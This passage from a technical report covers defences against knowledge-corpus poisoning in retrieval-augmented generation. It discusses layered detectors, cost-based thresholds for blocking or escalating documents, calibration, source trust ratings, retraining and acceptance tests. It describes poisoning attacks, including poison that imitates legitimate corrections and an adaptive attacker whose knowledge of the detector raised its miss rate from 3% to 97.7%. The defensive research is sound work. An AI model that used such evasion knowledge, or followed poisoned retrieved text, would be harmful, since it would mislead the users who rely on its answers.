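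The same addition roughly halved the tuned attack's success rate. When the poisoned documents paraphrased the question instead of copying it, the addition cut the success rate on Natural Questions from 32% to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%. Layers 1 and 2 look almost sufficient against the original attack mainly because layer 2 detects the copied question.

Extra layers of defence can help or harm, depending on the attack. An operator has to test the whole combination against each kind of attack, since the results for separate layers don't show how they will work together.

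### Pass, block or escalate

Once the checks have produced their scores, the system has to act on them. Kumar and Sahaym apply an older rule from research on classification that weighs the two possible errors by their costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a document is poisoned, and let a miss cost $r$ times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 1, passing the document has an expected cost of $pr$ and blocking it has an expected cost of $1-p$. Blocking is at least as good when

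$$pr \geq 1-p, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p \geq \frac{1}{1+r}.$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 20 times as harmful, as it might be in a system that gives medical advice, the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 0.05.

The rule also applies to whole answers, where the result depends on the base rate. When the first detector in the example raises an alarm, the chance of poison is only about 1%, so blocking the answer makes sense only if a miss is at least 102 times as harmful as a false alarm. If both detectors raise an alarm and their errors are independent, a miss needs to be only 1.13 times as harmful.

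The rule needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 90% of documents scored 0.9 are poisoned. Detectors trained on balanced data, with equal numbers of poisoned and clean documents, will not be calibrated in use. On balanced data, a score of 0.9 means the evidence favours poison by nine to one. If only 1 document in 10,000 is poisoned, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%. An operator who knows the base rate can correct for this, but it is usually unknown.

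Kumar and Sahaym's own detector illustrates the problem. They calibrated it on data in which 34% of the documents were poisoned, then ran it on sets in which 9% to 75% were. After they lengthened the poisoned medical documents with shuffled words, the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the true frequencies was 0.47. Where its scores were more informative, the rule reduced the total loss from errors by 38% in one test on legal documents and by 44% in one on medical documents, compared with a fixed threshold of 0.5.

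Some cases should be reviewed before the system blocks anything. If a review counts as much as $c$ false alarms and always gives the right verdict, then escalating has the lowest expected loss when $p$ lies between $c/r$ and $1-c$. With $r = 20$ and $c = 0.1$, the system would pass anything below 0.005, block anything above 0.9 and escalate the rest. Kumar and Sahaym describe a three-way rule of this kind but did not use it in their main tests.

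A person can rarely review a case while the user waits, so escalation would more often mean running a slower automated check, or answering with a warning and sending the case to a reviewer afterwards.

### Removal and retraining

After a confirmed attack, a tracing method such as RAGOrigin can find the documents responsible. The operator should first move them out of the searchable corpus without deleting them, so that a reviewer can restore any that turn out to be true. The operator should also clear any stored answers based on the poisoned documents, because the system could otherwise keep giving the answer "Fuji" after the passages are gone.

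The pipeline can use confirmed cases to update its trust in each source. Kumar and Sahaym simulated a rating that falls when reviewers find poison from a source and recovers when they find honest documents. The results depended heavily on how common the system assumed poison to be. At 34%, a source with a long clean record could supply 19 poisoned documents in a row before its rating fell to neutral. At 5%, it took only three. But at 5%, an honest source's rating also fell below neutral if reviewers wrongly judged 1.3% of its documents to be poisoned, compared with 11.5% when the assumed rate was 34%.

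An operator can also use new attacks as training data in RevPRAG's retraining loop. *RAGuard* suggests periodic retraining on newly discovered attacks too, but its own results from training on poisoned documents were mixed. With a retriever trained to rank poisoned documents lower, the attack success rate fell from 10.1% to 7.2% when 10% of the test data was poisoned, but rose from 6.1% to 9.1% when 5% was poisoned. The samples were small, so both changes may be due to chance.

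Retraining can also make a detector worse at recognising older attacks or change its false-positive rate. The operator should keep examples of old attacks in the training data and test each new version before it replaces the current one.

### Designs with and without internal access

Internal access matters mainly for the checks that run while the model answers.

| Step | Open model with internal access | Closed model |
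|---|---|---|
| Entry | Origin and content checks | The same |
| Retrieved set | Document filters, plus attention to each document | Document filters, plus the internals of a reranker or a stand-in model |
| Answer | A detector that reads activations, with almost no extra computation | Repeated answers with one document left out, or a separate answer from each document |
| Tracing | RAGForensics or RAGOrigin | The same, since neither needs the answering model's internals |
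| After a change of model | Collect new examples and retrain the activation detector | Test the thresholds again |

Checking every answer costs much more with a closed model than with an open one. ZKIP needs six model calls per question when the system retrieves five documents, or six million calls for the million questions in the example. It also needs the probabilities of the words in the answer, which not every vendor supplies. If ZKIP ran only on the first detector's 10,097 alarms, it would need about 50,000 extra calls. It could then remove false alarms but not catch any poison the first detector missed.

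An operator who uses an open model as a stand-in for a closed one should test whether poisoned documents that mislead the closed model also leave a signal in the open one.

### An acceptance test

Before relying on a pipeline, the operator should test it on attacks not used to train it or set its thresholds. The test should cover each attack family the system could face, with different numbers of poisoned documents and with obvious signs of how they were made removed. One test should hold out a whole corpus, and if the vendor might replace the answering model, another should hold out a whole answering model. Otherwise the results will show only that the detector recognises familiar material.

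At least one attacker in the test should know how the pipeline works. On Natural Questions, Kumar and Sahaym's detector missed 3% of poisoned documents from an ordinary attack. It missed 97.7% when they simulated an attacker who could learn whether the detector had let each document through.

The clean cases need as much care as the attacks. They should include honest sources that disagree, several honest sources that say the same thing in similar words, correct but unusual documents, and recent corrections. In 2020, for example, Nepal and China announced a new height for Everest, 8,848.86 metres, and for a while most existing pages gave an older figure. A contradiction filter might have rejected the correct pages because they were outnumbered, and so might a model relying on its training data.

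The lack of tests on legitimate corrections is an important gap in the existing evidence. CorruptRAG's poison imitates such corrections, but Kumar and Sahaym acknowledge that they never tested whether a detector can tell the two apart. *TRIS* includes a small test with ten questions about events after the model's training. Layer 3 removed none of the 50 clean documents, because it keeps a document when the model can't answer the question from its training. The test doesn't show what Layer 3 would do when the model confidently gives an outdated answer.

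Because poison is rare, the detector must also be tested on many clean questions. If it raises no false alarms on $n$ independent clean questions, the operator can be 95% confident only that its false-positive rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 300 questions, and below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000. These questions can come from the operator's own logs. At the base rate in the example, only about three of 30,000 logged questions would involve poison, so almost every alarm would be false.

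The operator should report the miss rate for each attack and the false-positive rate per question, and should compare answers with and without the pipeline, as Dahal and Xiong did.

The operator should report both the typical delay and the delay for the slowest 5% of questions, because an average alone can be misleading. The basic version of TRIS takes about 0.35 seconds per question, and layer 3 adds 16 to 19 seconds when it runs. If the system used layer 3 only when the first two layers disagreed, it would run for 21% of questions on HotpotQA. The average delay would then be about 4 seconds, but most users would wait less than half a second and about one in five would wait more than 16 seconds.
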